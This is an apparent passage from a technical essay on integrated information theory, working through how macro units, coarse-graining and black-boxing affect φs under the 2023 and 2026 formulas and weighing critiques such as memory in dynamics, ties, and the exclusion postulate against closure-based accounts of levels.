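β behaves the same way, with the roles of α and β swapped. The two macro units therefore act much like the copying pair, with some noise and a slight dependence of each unit on its own state. The 80-point interaction, which needed two units at once, has become a single strong connection from β to α.

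If both macro units are off now, the probability that both were off before is 0.699. Noising both connections lowers each unit's chance of staying off from 0.9932 to 0.6038, the average of 0.9932 and 0.2145. The two units contribute equally, so

φs = 0.699 × 2 × log₂(0.9932 ÷ 0.6038) = 1.004 ibits

This is about 23 times the best micro value.

Grouping reduces both noise and degeneracy here. The probability that everything stays off rises from 0.81 for the four micro units to 0.986 for the two macro units, a modest gain because the micro units were already fairly predictable in this state. The probability that everything *was* off rises from 0.13 to 0.70. φs is the smaller of the cause and effect values, which here is the cause value, so most of its improvement comes from removing degeneracy.

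The result of 1.004 is a lower bound, because Marshall and colleagues did not search every macro description of the four units and another might score higher. It still shows that the micro grain is not the maximum under the 2023 formula.

### Black-boxing over two updates

The last example needs the whole procedure. It has eight micro units, all on, in two mirrored halves, ABCD on the left and EFGH on the right. A and B are noisy copies of G. C is roughly an OR gate that reads A and B. D is more likely to be on when more of A, B and C are on, and it weakly influences A and B in return. Each unit is also slightly more likely to be on if it is already on. The right half works the same way, with E and F copying C, and G reading E and F.

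A signal from G therefore needs two updates to reach C, one to reach A and B and another to go from them to C. A description with one-step updates can't show C responding to G. Marshall and colleagues group each half into one macro unit whose update spans two steps. Each macro unit's state depends only on its output, which is C on the left and G on the right.

In the version of the table for the left half, the present state of G reaches A and B at the first micro update. After that, the units on the right receive only noise, so they can't relay the left half's signals back to it. Only the route from G through A and B to C remains, which is the influence of one macro unit on the other.

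At the micro grain, the highest φs is 0.135, for A, C, E and G (and the equivalent sets that swap B for A or F for E). The two macro units have a φs of 1.118.

This example mainly illustrates integration. Disrupting a connection between the halves does severe damage, compared with moderate damage for a connection inside a half. In the macro description, the only possible cuts go between the halves. The half ABCD qualifies as a unit because its φs of 0.030, though small, is higher than that of any smaller set inside it.

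D makes this possible. Without it, signals would run from A and B to C and never return within the half, so the φs of the half would be 0, as it is for the boxes in the 2018 example with relays.

### What the 2026 revision does to the examples

Marshall and colleagues made all the units in these examples noisy so that each system would always have alternative states, and said that further work would develop this idea of intrinsic differentiation. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, which came out eleven days before *Intrinsic units*, added the idea to the formula for φs, which can now be no higher than −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the specified state.

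This cap puts the macro units at a disadvantage. Counting α as on only when both gates are on made it very predictable, which was an advantage under the 2023 formula. α stays off with probability 0.997, so its differentiation is −log₂ 0.997, about 0.004 ibits, and the cap lowers its φs from 0.788 to 0.004. The micro pair has much more differentiation (0.148), so its φs stays at 0.005, about 0.001 ibits higher than α's.

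Mayner, Marshall and Tononi recalculated this example with different amounts of noise. They replaced the 5% chance of turning on with a parameter p, and set the chance of staying on when both gates are on to 1 − p. The pair qualified as a macro unit at every p between 0 and 0.5, but α had a higher φs than the pair only when p was above 0.096. A direct calculation from the paper's formulas gives a crossover nearer 0.056, but the 0.05 used in the original example is below both figures.

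They kept the same mapping throughout. The criterion for intrinsic units, however, calls for whichever mapping gives the highest φs, and the revised formula changes which one that is. Neither paper compares the mappings under both formulas, but one can do so from the table for the two gates:

| Description of A and B, both off | φs, 2023 formula | φs, 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Two micro units | 0.005 | 0.005 |
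| One unit, on when both are on | 0.788 | 0.004 |
| One unit, on when A is on | 0.253 | 0.082 |
| One unit, on when at least one is on | 0.162 | 0.148 |
| One unit, on when A and B match | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The other mappings swap the labels "on" and "off", swap the roles of A and B, or score about 0.001. Under the revised formula, the best macro unit is on when at least one gate is on and off when both are off. The off state persists with probability 0.9025, so the macro unit has as much differentiation as the pair. Its φs is 0.148, almost thirty times the pair's. The macro grain therefore still has the higher φs at a noise level of 0.05, but the mapping differs from the published one and the score is much smaller than the published score.

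The coarse-graining example follows the same pattern, though *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* doesn't reanalyse it. With the mapping from *Intrinsic units*, both macro units stay off with probability 0.986, which caps φs at about 0.020. This is less than the φs of a row of micro units, which is 0.044 and unaffected by the cap. If each macro unit is instead on when at least one of its micro units is on, the macro system has a φs of 0.207 under either formula. This is again higher than the micro value, but by a factor of about five instead of 23. Other mappings or longer updates might give an even higher φs.

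For the black-boxing example, one can bound the revised φs without the full table. The two macro units have two connections between them, and noising a connection contributes at most 1 ibit times the probability of the specified state. A φs of 1.118 therefore requires that probability to be at least 0.56, so the revised φs can be at most −log₂ 0.56, or 0.84. The revised φs would fall below the best micro value of 0.135 if the probability were above 0.91. That seems likely with the published mapping, because Marshall and colleagues describe this system's macro table as very similar to the one in the coarse-graining example, where the probability is 0.986. As in the other two examples, a different mapping might restore the macro units' advantage.

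Mayner, Marshall and Tononi expect macro systems often to have more differentiation than their micro counterparts, because macro systems inherit randomness from their micro units, background units can fluctuate during a long update, and many micro configurations can realise the same macro state. These factors do add alternatives, but the examples show that grouping can also remove them. If a mapping merges everything the system is likely to do next into one state, the macro unit has almost no alternatives, however noisy its constituents are.

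### The same gates when both are on

Both papers analyse the two AND gates only when both are off. Applying the same formulas when both gates are on, and considering only one-step updates, leads to a different choice of units.

In this state, each gate depends heavily on the other. If A's input from B is replaced by a coin toss, A's chance of staying on falls from 0.95 to 0.5. Under the 2023 formula, the two micro units have a φs of 1.67 ibits, while a single on-or-off unit can have at most 1 ibit, so grouping the two gates into one unit always gives a lower value. The intrinsic units are therefore one macro unit when the gates are off and two micro units when they are on.

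The revised formula also gives a state-dependent answer, but a different one. The pair is now so predictable that its φs is only 0.014. Its past is even more certain than its future, because if both gates are on, both were almost certainly on before. Each gate alone, with its partner on in the background, noisily copies its own state and has a φs of 0.074. The pair is therefore no longer maximally irreducible within, so it can't form a macro unit. The rules exclude this unit even though the mapping "on when at least one is on" would have given it a φs of 0.278, the highest value available. A and B become two separate one-unit complexes.

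Fekete and colleagues worried that the grain with the most integrated information might change from one moment to the next, and the two-gate example shows that it can. Whether anything similar happens in a brain depends on how often its units come near the point where the grain changes, and we can't learn that from a network of two gates.

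## Whether the measure is defined for real physical systems

The two AND gates have a complete table of probabilities because they are an invented example. The same calculation on a brain would require such a table at every grain that competes for the highest φs. Barrett and Mediano argued in 2019 that most physical systems have no such table, even in principle. They found three problems with the Φ of IIT 3.0, and in April 2026 Barrett and colleagues raised two of them against IIT 4.0.

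IIT 4.0 has largely removed the other problem, choosing a distance between states, because its intrinsic difference compares probabilities of a single state. The earlier earth mover's distance counted the units that differ, which is enough for on-or-off units, but units with many levels allow several distances. The states (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 7 apart if one adds the differences, 5 apart in a straight line, and 4 apart if only the larger difference counts.

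### Descriptions that depend on the past

Every version of the measure since 2008 uses the probability of the next state given the present one. Krohn and Ostwald note in *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) that Φ therefore requires a process with the *Markov property*, meaning that the past affects the future only through the present state. A system that has this property at a fine grain can lose it at a coarser one.

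The two noisy AND gates are an example. Under the revised formula, the best macro unit was on when at least one gate was on. Suppose this unit is on now. If only one gate is on, the unit has a 10.7% chance of staying on, but if both gates are on, the chance is 99.75%. The state "on" doesn't distinguish these cases, but the unit's history gives some indication:

| What one knows about the unit's past | Chance that it stays on |
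|---|---|
| It was off one step ago | 13% |
| Nothing, but the gates have run undisturbed for a long time | 29% |
| It has been on for many steps | 90% |

A unit that has just come on almost always has one gate on by chance, while one that has been on for a long time probably has both gates on. The grouped description therefore has memory, although the gates have none. The unit's present state alone doesn't determine its probability of staying on.

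Barrett and colleagues conclude that IIT's calculation is undefined for any system whose dynamics have memory at even one grain, because the theory has to compare all grains. They add that brain dynamics have memory at the grains researchers typically use. Barrett and Mediano cite evidence of memory at levels from scalp recordings down to the currents through single membrane channels.

The four-step procedure in *Intrinsic units* avoids this problem by averaging with equal weights over all the micro sequences that count as on. In this example, those sequences are three single states, and the average of 10.7%, 10.7% and 99.75% is about 40%. This method gives a number for any grouping, with or without memory. The 40% doesn't predict what the unit will do after a particular history, but IIT needs only the response to an intervention.

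The macro probabilities are therefore well defined for any network with a known, memoryless micro TPM. Barrett and colleagues also write that nobody has investigated how to maximise over grainings. That claim is too strong for such networks, because *Intrinsic units* describes a method, and they cite its preprint.

But the equal weights affect the result. With them, the unit's φs when it is off is 0.148 ibits under the revised formula. If the experimenter instead turned the unit on using the long-run frequencies of its three micro states, φs would be 0.093 ibits. With the frequencies typical of a unit that has just come on, it would be 0.013 ibits.

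Barrett and Mediano themselves give the best argument for equal weights. They argue that any other choice would depend on information that some observer happens to have. But this argument assumes that the list of micro states is already settled. Suppose "both gates on" consisted of ten finer states, while each of the other two states had only one. Equal weights over the finer states would then raise the chance of staying on from 40% to 85%.

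So the procedure moves the objection to the micro level, where IIT assumes the properties that its critics doubt. Marshall and colleagues assume that the micro TPM is complete, that the micro units have two states and update in discrete steps, and that the next state depends only on the present one. If the finest units we could set and observe had memory too, we couldn't start the calculation.

There is some reason to expect a complete description to be memoryless, since memory often means that the description leaves something out. If we record only A in the copying pair, its next value always matches its previous value, not its present one. Recording B as well removes the memory. Physicists also choose their variables so that the present state determines what follows, as Johannes Kleiner and Sean Tull point out in a mathematical reconstruction of IIT.

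Nobody has such a description of a brain, and Marshall and colleagues accept that full knowledge of the micro TPM is unattainable in practice. They also describe a constant TPM as a convenient assumption and expect the TPM to change at every update. If a neuron's firing alters how it responds later, what happens next depends on past firing as well as on which neurons are firing now. To make the description memoryless, the state would also have to include whatever the firing changed, such as the strengths of the synapses.

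Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, tried to remove the requirement for memoryless dynamics by defining effects by the whole trajectory that follows a state. To find the effect of one part on another, they set the first part to its present state, average over all states of everything else, and follow the second part's probabilities through time. They use the neighbouring step if time is discrete, as before, but prefer the value that the probabilities approach in the distant future if time is continuous.

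They don't consider this a satisfactory general definition, and a simple case shows one difficulty. Suppose a unit flips at random moments, once a second on average. In the distant future it is equally likely to be on or off, whatever its state is now, so by this definition its current state has no effect on its future state. The same would be true of any noisy system whose state eventually stops depending on where it started.

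Barrett and colleagues object to an earlier step, the average over the other parts' present states. It accounts for those parts' present states but not their past states, and both matter when a description has memory. Kleiner and Tull assume that each state has its own trajectory, which is close to assuming the property they wanted to do without.

### Continuous variables and fields

Averaging with equal weights also requires a finite number of states, or at least a bounded range. Barrett and Mediano illustrate this with a counter that goes up or down by 1 at random at each step, and a unit that is on whenever the counter is above some threshold. The unit can turn off only from the lowest position above the threshold, and then only half the time. With N equally likely positions above the threshold, the unit stays on with probability 1 − 1/(2N), which is 95% for ten positions and 99.95% for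 a thousand. This probability approaches 100% as N grows, so with an unbounded counter the unit would seem never to turn off, although such a random walk is certain to come back down to the threshold eventually.

They considered treating longer and longer stretches of the past as random, to see whether the result settles down. They argue that it would not for some systems, like this counter, because their long-run statistics never stabilize.

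A neuron's voltage raises the same problem, since nobody can state its exact limits. Kleiner and Tull point out that a uniform distribution exists on any bounded interval. For unbounded quantities, they suggest using a standard measure of size, such as length on a line, and averaging over a large enough finite region.

The size of the region can change the answer. Suppose a unit is on whenever a neuron's voltage is above −50 millivolts. If we choose the voltage uniformly between −100 and 0 millivolts, the unit is on half the time, and its state shares 1 bit of information with the voltage. If we choose it uniformly between −100 and 100 millivolts, the unit is on three-quarters of the time, and its state shares 0.81 bits with the voltage.

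Even exact limits on a variable's range don't determine which quantity to treat as uniformly distributed. For example, a sensor that turns on when a liquid's pH is below 7 would be on half the time if every pH from 6 to 8 were equally likely. But pH is a logarithm of hydrogen ion concentration, and if every concentration in that range were equally likely, the sensor would be on 91% of the time. Physics may supply a natural choice for basic quantities such as position, but it is less clear that biology does.

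IIT's answer is to use only discrete units. The two-state rule limits how finely one can divide each unit's states, and the search for the highest φs could choose the threshold between the two states. But the search has to start from a finest level. If matter can always be divided further, the number of units has no limit, and Barrett and Mediano point out that one would have to show that integrated information stays bounded as the description becomes finer. Albantakis and colleagues list the assumption of a discrete, finite set of "atomic" units among the ways IIT may turn out to be wrong, because that assumption may be incompatible with current physics.

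Barrett and colleagues point out that the most successful theories in physics, such as general relativity and the standard model of particle physics, describe continuous fields that evolve in continuous time. Space and time might be discrete at the scale where quantum gravity matters, but IIT doesn't base its units on any such claim.

They favour reformulating the theory so that it applies to the configuration of a field at one moment, in particular the brain's electromagnetic field. The formula would not refer to past or future states or to separate units, so it would avoid both the problem of memory and the choice of grain. It would also drop IIT's current criterion for existence, the power to affect and be affected. No one has yet produced such a formula.

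### When several answers tie

Even with a complete TPM, the procedure may not give a single value of Φ. In IIT 3.0, several candidates often tie as the cause of a subset of units. Φ depends on the chosen cause's probability distribution as well as its score, so choosing a different candidate can change Φ.

Hanson and Walker calculate Φ for a system of an AND gate and an OR gate, both off, in which each gate takes input from itself and the other. The AND gate, the OR gate and the two together tie as the cause of the AND gate's state. If the AND gate were the only subset with a cause and an effect, Φ would be 5/36 with both gates as its cause and effect, but 5/72 with the AND gate alone. Hanson and Walker followed every tie through the full calculation and found 83 possible values of Φ, including zero. The software PyPhi reports only one of them, 0.09.

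They then checked ten systems for which researchers had published a value. Only the copying pair had a unique Φ. In three systems, including the AND and OR gates, Φ could be either positive or zero. The group of three components that Marshall and others had identified in the yeast cell cycle had 244 possible values between 0 and 0.83, and the published value was 0.09.

Several people had already proposed ways to break ties. Oizumi and colleagues suggested choosing the cause that involves the most units. Krohn and Ostwald suggested choosing the one with the fewest, on the principle that one shouldn't multiply causes beyond necessity. Neither rule works if the tied causes are the same size. Hanson and Walker show that this can happen with three gates that each output the majority value of three inputs. Krohn and Ostwald also proposed adding up the tied scores. This gives a unique Φ, but it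 leaves out the distributions from which the theory derives the quality of an experience.

In *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* (2019), the philosopher Kyumin Moon calls the problem the underdetermination of qualia (the felt qualities of experience) and blames the exclusion postulate for it. Moon's solution is to select none of the tied causes, because removing any one of them leaves the score unchanged. Hanson and Walker object that this gives the AND and OR gates a Φ of 0, although each gate clearly combines information from both inputs.

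IIT 4.0 prevents most of these ties from affecting φs. If several causes or effects of a whole system tie, Albantakis and colleagues choose the one with the highest integrated information, and any ties that remain leave φs unchanged. Ties within the system can still affect Φ, so they choose the cause or effect that gives the highest Φ. They expect any options still tied after this to be identical from the system's own perspective. This is plausible for symmetrical systems, but they don't prove it.

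The rule for tied complexes has stranger results. If overlapping systems tie for the highest φs, Marshall and colleagues discard all of them and move on to the next best. For example, suppose three units, A, B and C, are in a row and all off. A and C each have a 10% chance of being on next if B is off and a 90% chance if B is on. B has a 10% chance, which rises by 40 percentage points for each neighbour that is on. The pairs AB and BC both have a φs of 0.26 ibits, and all three units together have 0.16. Because the pairs tie and share B, the rule discards both, and the complex consists of all three units despite their lower φs.

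If B's chance instead rises by 41 points for A and 39 for C, AB is the complex, with a φs of 0.27, and C is no longer part of it. The definition in *Intrinsic units*, read strictly, gives a third answer, that the symmetrical row contains no complex, because it requires a complex to have a higher φs than every system that overlaps it.

How much this matters depends on how often ties occur in real systems. Hanson and Walker argue that ties become more common as systems grow, because the number of candidates grows faster than the number of possible scores. But their count of scores wrongly assumes that there are at most n² ways to divide n equal portions of probability among n states. For four states that would be 16 ways, when there are 35. Exact ties usually come from symmetry, which is common among identical logic gates and unlikely among noisy components that all differ slightly. In real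 systems, the more likely problem is the sudden change in the example above, where a difference of one percentage point changed which units belonged to the complex.

### The number of possible descriptions

To find the intrinsic units, one also has to compare every way of defining a macro unit's states. If a unit has n constituents and an update of τ steps, its constituents can go through 2^(τn) sequences of states. Each sequence can count as on or off, and the two mappings that treat all sequences alike don't count, which leaves

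2^(2^(τn)) − 2

mappings, according to Marshall and colleagues.

| Constituents | Micro updates per macro update | Possible mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | 65,534 |
| 4 | 1 | 65,534 |
| 4 | 2 | about 10^77 |
| 8 | 2 | a number with 19,729 digits |

A computer that checked a billion billion mappings a second would need about 10^51 years to check every mapping for a unit of four constituents over two updates. Their black-boxing example has two macro units of this size. They tried only one pair of mappings, so their result of 1.118 is a lower bound.

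Building the unit from two pairs, over two updates of those pairs, reduces the number to about 13 million. The criterion allows this only if the pairs, treated as units, have a higher φs together than the four constituents do.

Even if nobody can finish the search, the measure is defined as long as a maximum exists, so the size of the search is a problem only for testing the theory. A maximum must exist in a finite network with a fixed limit on the length of updates, because there are only finitely many descriptions to compare. Nobody has shown that one exists for continuous matter.

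Finding the best mapping adds another search to those over subsets of units and over partitions. Albantakis and colleagues describe the combined searches as several nested combinatorial explosions, and say that a full analysis is possible only for idealised systems of a few units. They are working on approximations and bounds for the true value.

### What researchers have calculated

The examples in *Intrinsic units* have two, four and eight micro units, and the largest network in *System Integrated Information* also has eight. The 2018 work on black-boxing analyzed a highly regular network of 55 gates, using the older Φ. All of these are invented networks of on-or-off units that update together, and their designers wrote down the TPMs.

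Some published calculations use models of real things, such as the yeast cell cycle or the protein p53. These models reduce each component to two or three states and treat it as indivisible, so they don't show what the components' own parts would contribute. The fruit-fly analysis used real recordings, but Leung and Tsuchiya estimated its TPMs from passive observation.

Barrett and colleagues state that nobody has run IIT's calculation on a realistic model of any physical system. A neuron has parts at many scales, down to individual particles, and a realistic calculation would have to compare all of these levels. Marshall and colleagues expect their criterion to be at most a rough guide to which tissue and units to investigate in real brains.

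## Whether a maximum should decide what the units are

Suppose someone finished the search and found the description of a brain with the highest φs. They would still need a reason to think that this description gives the units of experience. Marshall and colleagues give one, which has five steps:

1. Every experience is definite, with neither more nor less content than it has.
2. The system that supports it must therefore be definite too, with one border and a particular grain for each unit.
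3. A micro unit's causal power must not count more than once, so overlapping candidates can't all exist.
4. Among competing candidates, the one that exists is the one that exists the most.
5. φs measures how far a system exists as one thing, so the units are those of the candidate with the highest φs.

### From a definite experience to a single grain

Most people would agree that an experience has definite content. The exclusion axiom, as Barrett and colleagues state it, adds that no other experience with more or less content exists alongside that experience. They think this is the only one of the six axioms that introspection doesn't make obvious. They refer readers to a 2018 paper by the philosopher Tim Bayne for problems with starting from axioms at all.

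Introspection may show that your own experience has limits, but it can't show that nothing overlaps it. If part of your brain also supported a smaller experience, perhaps of sound alone, that experience would belong to another subject and you would have no access to it. In Tononi's 2004 model of the hemispheres, a complex of 72 bits and one of 10 bits shared sixteen units, and both complexes were definite.

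Marshall and colleagues defend exclusion by arguing that it would explain why individual brains are conscious and nations are not, and why we see motion in a film shown at 30 frames a second but never notice single neurons firing. They suggest that if the brain's intrinsic units are minicolumns, an update might last about 30 milliseconds, in line with estimates of how far apart in time two stimuli must be before people stop perceiving them as simultaneous.

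A lack of detail in experience doesn't imply a lack of detail in whatever supports it. A thermometer shows one temperature, although the liquid inside it has many molecules. Inferring the grain of the substrate from the grain of experience also requires accepting IIT's claim that the distinctions and relations among a complex's units fully account for what the experience is like. Someone who rejects that claim can agree that experience is definite and have no view about its units.

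The ban on counting causal power twice is reasonable, but it doesn't require choosing one level over the others. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) divide the information a system processes between its levels. One of their examples is a ring of on-or-off cells. A cell will be on at the next step if an odd number of three cells (itself and its two neighbours) are on now. This rule never changes whether the total number of "on" cells is odd or even. In a ring of ten cells, the present state gives 10 bits of information about the next. One bit concerns whether the total is odd or even, and the other 9 concern the details. No information is counted twice, and neither level excludes the other. Hoel's revised theory of causal emergence, in which each level adds only its own contribution, works in a similar way.

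The argument then rests mainly on the principle of maximal existence. Marshall and colleagues argue that there must be a reason why a complex consists of these units and not others, and that having the highest φs is such a reason. That is a reason, but "always use the finest units" would be an equally definite rule. Ordinary things also don't exclude one another in this way, since a street and the houses on it both exist even though they share bricks.

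Marshall and colleagues would say that a street exists only from the outside, like the levels of the brain that scientists study but that don't have the highest φs. They call the units of such levels "extrinsic units". This reply is consistent, but it means no ordinary example can support the principle, because the principle applies only to a kind of existence we know from one case, our own experience.

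It is also unclear whether φs is the right quantity to maximise. IIT identifies the amount of consciousness with Φ, and a candidate with a slightly lower φs can have a much higher Φ. Someone could accept IIT's principle that what exists is what exists the most and still rank the candidates by Φ instead.

### Dependence on surroundings, and sudden switches

In 2019 the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch objected that exclusion conflicts with another of IIT's axioms, intrinsicality, according to which an experience exists for itself. Under exclusion, whether a system is conscious depends partly on the matter around it.

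The row of three units, A, B and C, in which the pairs AB and BC tied for the highest φs, shows how this happens. There, C had a 90% chance of being on next if B was on. Suppose that only this chance changes:

| C's chance of being on next if B is on | φs of AB (ibits) | φs of BC (ibits) | The complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.26 | 0.25 | AB |
| 95% | 0.26 | 0.27 | BC |

All three units together have a φs of about 0.16 in both cases, and the 2023 and 2026 formulas give the same values. A, B and the connections between them are the same in both rows, yet A and B form a complex in only one. In the other row, A belongs to no complex. By the same reasoning, if a larger system that included your brain came to have a higher φs than your brain alone, your separate experience would end, even if your brain worked exactly as before.

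Barrett and colleagues reply that the objection misreads "intrinsic". In their view, the word means that consciousness doesn't depend on any outside observer's point of view, though outside matter can still affect consciousness. On that reading the two axioms are compatible, since which pair has the higher φs is a fact about the three units that doesn't depend on an observer. The surroundings also matter in IIT because the state of the background units affects a system's φs.

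The reply removes the contradiction but weakens the notion of intrinsicality. Being the tallest person in a room doesn't depend on an observer, but it does depend on who else is there. If being conscious is like that, a system's power over itself is not enough to make it conscious, because that power must also exceed that of every overlapping system. Many people who find intrinsicality attractive probably had in mind the stronger idea that consciousness depends only on the system itself.

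The example also shows that a tiny change can switch which units form the complex. If C's chance is 89.9%, AB is the complex, and if it is 90.1%, BC is. IIT's rule requires no minimum margin, so any difference in φs is enough. The winning φs is almost the same on both sides of the switch, but the complex loses A and gains C.

A switch of grain could have much larger consequences. Suppose a patch of tissue can be described as either 100 micro units or 10 macro units, with nearly equal φs. The 10 units have 1,023 subsets that might form distinctions, and the 100 units have about 10^30. Φ adds up the distinctions and the relations between them, so a tiny change in one connection could switch the grain and multiply or divide the amount of consciousness by an enormous factor.

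Defenders of the rule can point out that nature also contains sudden changes, such as water freezing after it cools smoothly. But when water freezes, its density, hardness and many other properties change at the same point, and anyone can measure them. When a different set of units becomes the complex, the probabilities that govern the system's behaviour barely change, so a person whose experience changed in this way would go on behaving and speaking almost exactly as before.

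One could soften the rule by requiring a candidate's φs to exceed its rivals' by some margin. But the axioms don't determine how large the margin should be, and candidates whose values differ by less than the margin would still overlap. Barrett and colleagues treat the shifting of borders from moment to moment as a normal consequence of IIT. How troubling this shifting is depends on whether the leading candidates in real brains have similar values of φs, which nobody knows.

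### Whether only the finest level does any causal work

A more basic objection, which Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi took up in 2013, is that the fine units already do all the causing, so there is none left for coarse units to do. The classic version is the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's argument about mental causes.

This reasoning and IIT's both rule out double counting of causes, so if one thing fully accounts for an event, a second thing can't also be its cause. Reductionists assign the causal power to the finest level, while IIT assigns it to the level with the highest φs.

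Grasso, Albantakis and colleagues (2021), in *Causal reductionism and causal structures*, answer that the objection confuses causing with predicting. Suppose one neuron drives two others, B and B′, and B drives a further neuron, C. Recording B′ lets you predict when C will fire, but stimulating B′ does nothing to C. Grasso and colleagues accept that a complete fine description predicts everything a system will do, and that no coarse description predicts better, but they deny that it therefore lists every cause.

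Their main example involves three kinds of simulated frog that eat small bugs, which appear on the left or the right. A "super-bug", a left-bug and a right-bug joined together, eats frogs. The first kind of frog has three central neurons, one of which fires for super-bugs and makes the frog jump over them. The second kind has only two, a left-bug detector and a right-bug detector, and also jumps over the super-bug when both fire together. The third kind is half a frog, with a single central neuron. When two half-frogs sit side by side in front of a super-bug, each jumps to its own side and both escape by luck.

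If one lists only the causes of single neurons, the super-bug is a cause in the three-neuron frog but not in the two-neuron frog, which detects super-bugs just as well. Such a list also doesn't distinguish the two-neuron frog from the two lucky half-frogs. Grasso and Albantakis instead test whether the pair of neurons has a cause of its own, by separating the two neurons and seeing whether the super-bug becomes a less probable cause of their joint firing. It does in the two-neuron frog but not in the pair of half-frogs.

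This is a good argument that a set of neurons can have a cause that its members lack individually, but a weaker one against reductionism. A reductionist can say that the wiring, which belongs to the fine description, already distinguishes the two-neuron frog from the half-frogs. The frog example also doesn't bear directly on grain, because the pair of neurons is a combination of fine units and doesn't replace them.

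Grasso and Albantakis treat grain separately, with a model of three interacting groups that stand for minicolumns. Each group has two on-or-off input units and an output unit with three states. They measure how strongly a present state specifies its cause:

| Change of description | Finer | Coarser |
|---|---|---|
| Two input units, or one unit that counts how many inputs are on | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| One fine update, or two updates taken as one | 0 | 0.28 |
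| Three states for each group, or two | 0.28 | 0.41 |

In the row about input units, the two causes are the same physical event, since the count is two exactly when both inputs are on. So the higher value must come from the calculation, which has three alternatives instead of four and can no longer cut between the two inputs. The row about updates is more persuasive, because signals between groups take two updates to arrive and their effect can't be seen over a shorter interval. A reductionist could still follow the signal one update at a time.

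Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, make a similar case with a simulated creature that catches or avoids falling blocks, and responds correctly to 97.7% of them. The creature has 72 logic gates, most of them grouped into black boxes of 10 to 17 gates that update once every four gate updates. IIT 3.0's Φ is higher for the black boxes than for the gates. The researchers found causes for parts of each action among the gates, but found a cause for the whole action only among the black boxes. The gates are noiseless, however, so the 2026 formula would give a φs of 0 at both levels.

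Neither side can settle this by appeal to the system's behaviour, because both accept the same table of micro probabilities. They disagree about what, besides that table, counts as a fact about causes.

### Levels that predict themselves

Other researchers choose levels by predictability rather than causal power. They look for descriptions whose future states they can predict without information about lower levels.

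*Informational closure* is the simplest version. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) traces it to work by Bertschinger and others in 2006. If X is the present fine state, Y the present coarse state and Y′ the next coarse state, the level is closed if

I(Y′; X | Y) = 0

This conditional mutual information measures how much X adds to one's knowledge of Y′ when one already knows Y. In 2020, Chang and colleagues made closure the basis of information closure theory, a theory of consciousness.

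The best case for closure is that it identifies levels that have their own rules. Rosas and colleagues use a model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule either moves to the other chamber or stays where it is. The number of molecules in the left chamber is a closed level, because the chance that it rises or falls depends only on the number, not on which molecules are there. Anyone who wants to predict, simulate or control that number can ignore the individual molecules. Similarly, when a program adds two numbers, the result doesn't depend on what each electron in the chip is doing.

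The two noisy AND gates show what closure picks and how this compares with the maximum. Both gates are off, and the closure column assumes that all four states of the gates are equally likely:

| Description of the two gates | What the gates' exact state adds (bits) | φs, 2023 formula | φs, 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether both are on | 0.00001 | 0.788 | 0.004 |
| Whether A is on | 0.36 | 0.253 | 0.082 |
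| Whether at least one is on | 0.48 | 0.162 | 0.148 |
| Whether they match | 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Under the 2023 formula, the two criteria nearly agree, because the description with the highest φs is almost perfectly closed. Under the 2026 formula, the description with the highest φs is the one furthest from closure. "At least one is on" hides whether one gate or two are on, which strongly affects what happens next.

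"Match" is the only exactly closed description with two states, but it is a poor unit. Two gates that match now have a 90.5% chance of matching next, and two that don't match have an 89.6% chance. Because the description is closed, knowing the gates' exact states doesn't improve the prediction, but knowing whether they match barely improves it either. A description can therefore be closed and still have little or no influence on its own future.

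### Starting from a question

Computational mechanics, a method for finding the simplest model that predicts a series of observations, starts instead from what somebody wants to predict. It puts two histories in the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore (2003) use this idea to define the large-scale states of physics, such as the pressure and volume of a gas. They begin with the quantities one can observe. If the past of these quantities helps to predict their future even once their present values are known, the description is incomplete, and one draws finer distinctions until only the present matters. The result is the coarsest description that contains the original observations and has no memory.

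For the two gates, the number of states needed for a description without memory depends on what is recorded first. Someone who records whether the gates match needs only the two states they started with. Someone who records whether at least one gate is on has to separate "one on" from "both on" and needs three. Someone who records only gate A needs all four, because what A does next depends on B.

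Shalizi and Moore accept this. They argue that the starting question is subjective ("Nature has no preferred questions"), but that once somebody has asked it, the system's dynamics determine the states. A description of a fluid by its local densities and one by its total energy can both be right, because they answer different questions.

Shalizi and Moore rank levels by the proportion of the information in the present state that bears on the future. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help to predict the energy a millisecond later, an efficiency of 87%. For the exact state of all the molecules, the efficiency is about 50%, even over a nanosecond. Like the maximum rule, this measure can favour a coarse level. But they use it to say when one level emerges from another, and in their account the lower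 level still exists.

### Closure of the whole computation

Rosas and colleagues combine the two approaches. They represent each level by its *ε-machine*, which consists of the level's causal states and the probabilities of moving between them. They call a coarse level *computationally closed* if merging states of the fine level's ε-machine produces the coarse level's ε-machine, and *causally closed* if all the distinctions needed to predict the coarse level are available at that level. They proved that causal closure and informational closure are equivalent, and that both imply computational closure when the coarse level is formed by grouping present states.

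The reverse isn't true. Some levels may be computationally closed only while the system keeps its usual long-run frequencies, so an outside disturbance can break the closure. *Emergence* (2025), a review, therefore describes computational closure as the less restrictive condition. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) reserves the term "emergent level" for levels that are informationally closed.

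This framework picks out a family of nested levels. The four states of the AND gates have 15 possible groupings, five of which are closed: the four separate states, two groupings with three states, "match", and the trivial grouping that puts all the states together. In another of Rosas and colleagues' examples, a walker moves at random through a network of tightly linked communities. Which community comes next depends only on the present one, and the size of the next community depends only on the size of the present one. So nodes, communities and community sizes are three closed levels of one process.

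Using ε-machines also removes some of the trivial cases. If a system includes a stream of coin tosses unconnected to anything else, the tosses are informationally closed. But their ε-machine has only one state, because past tosses don't help to predict future ones, so Rosas and colleagues put the stream in the same class as a description that never changes.

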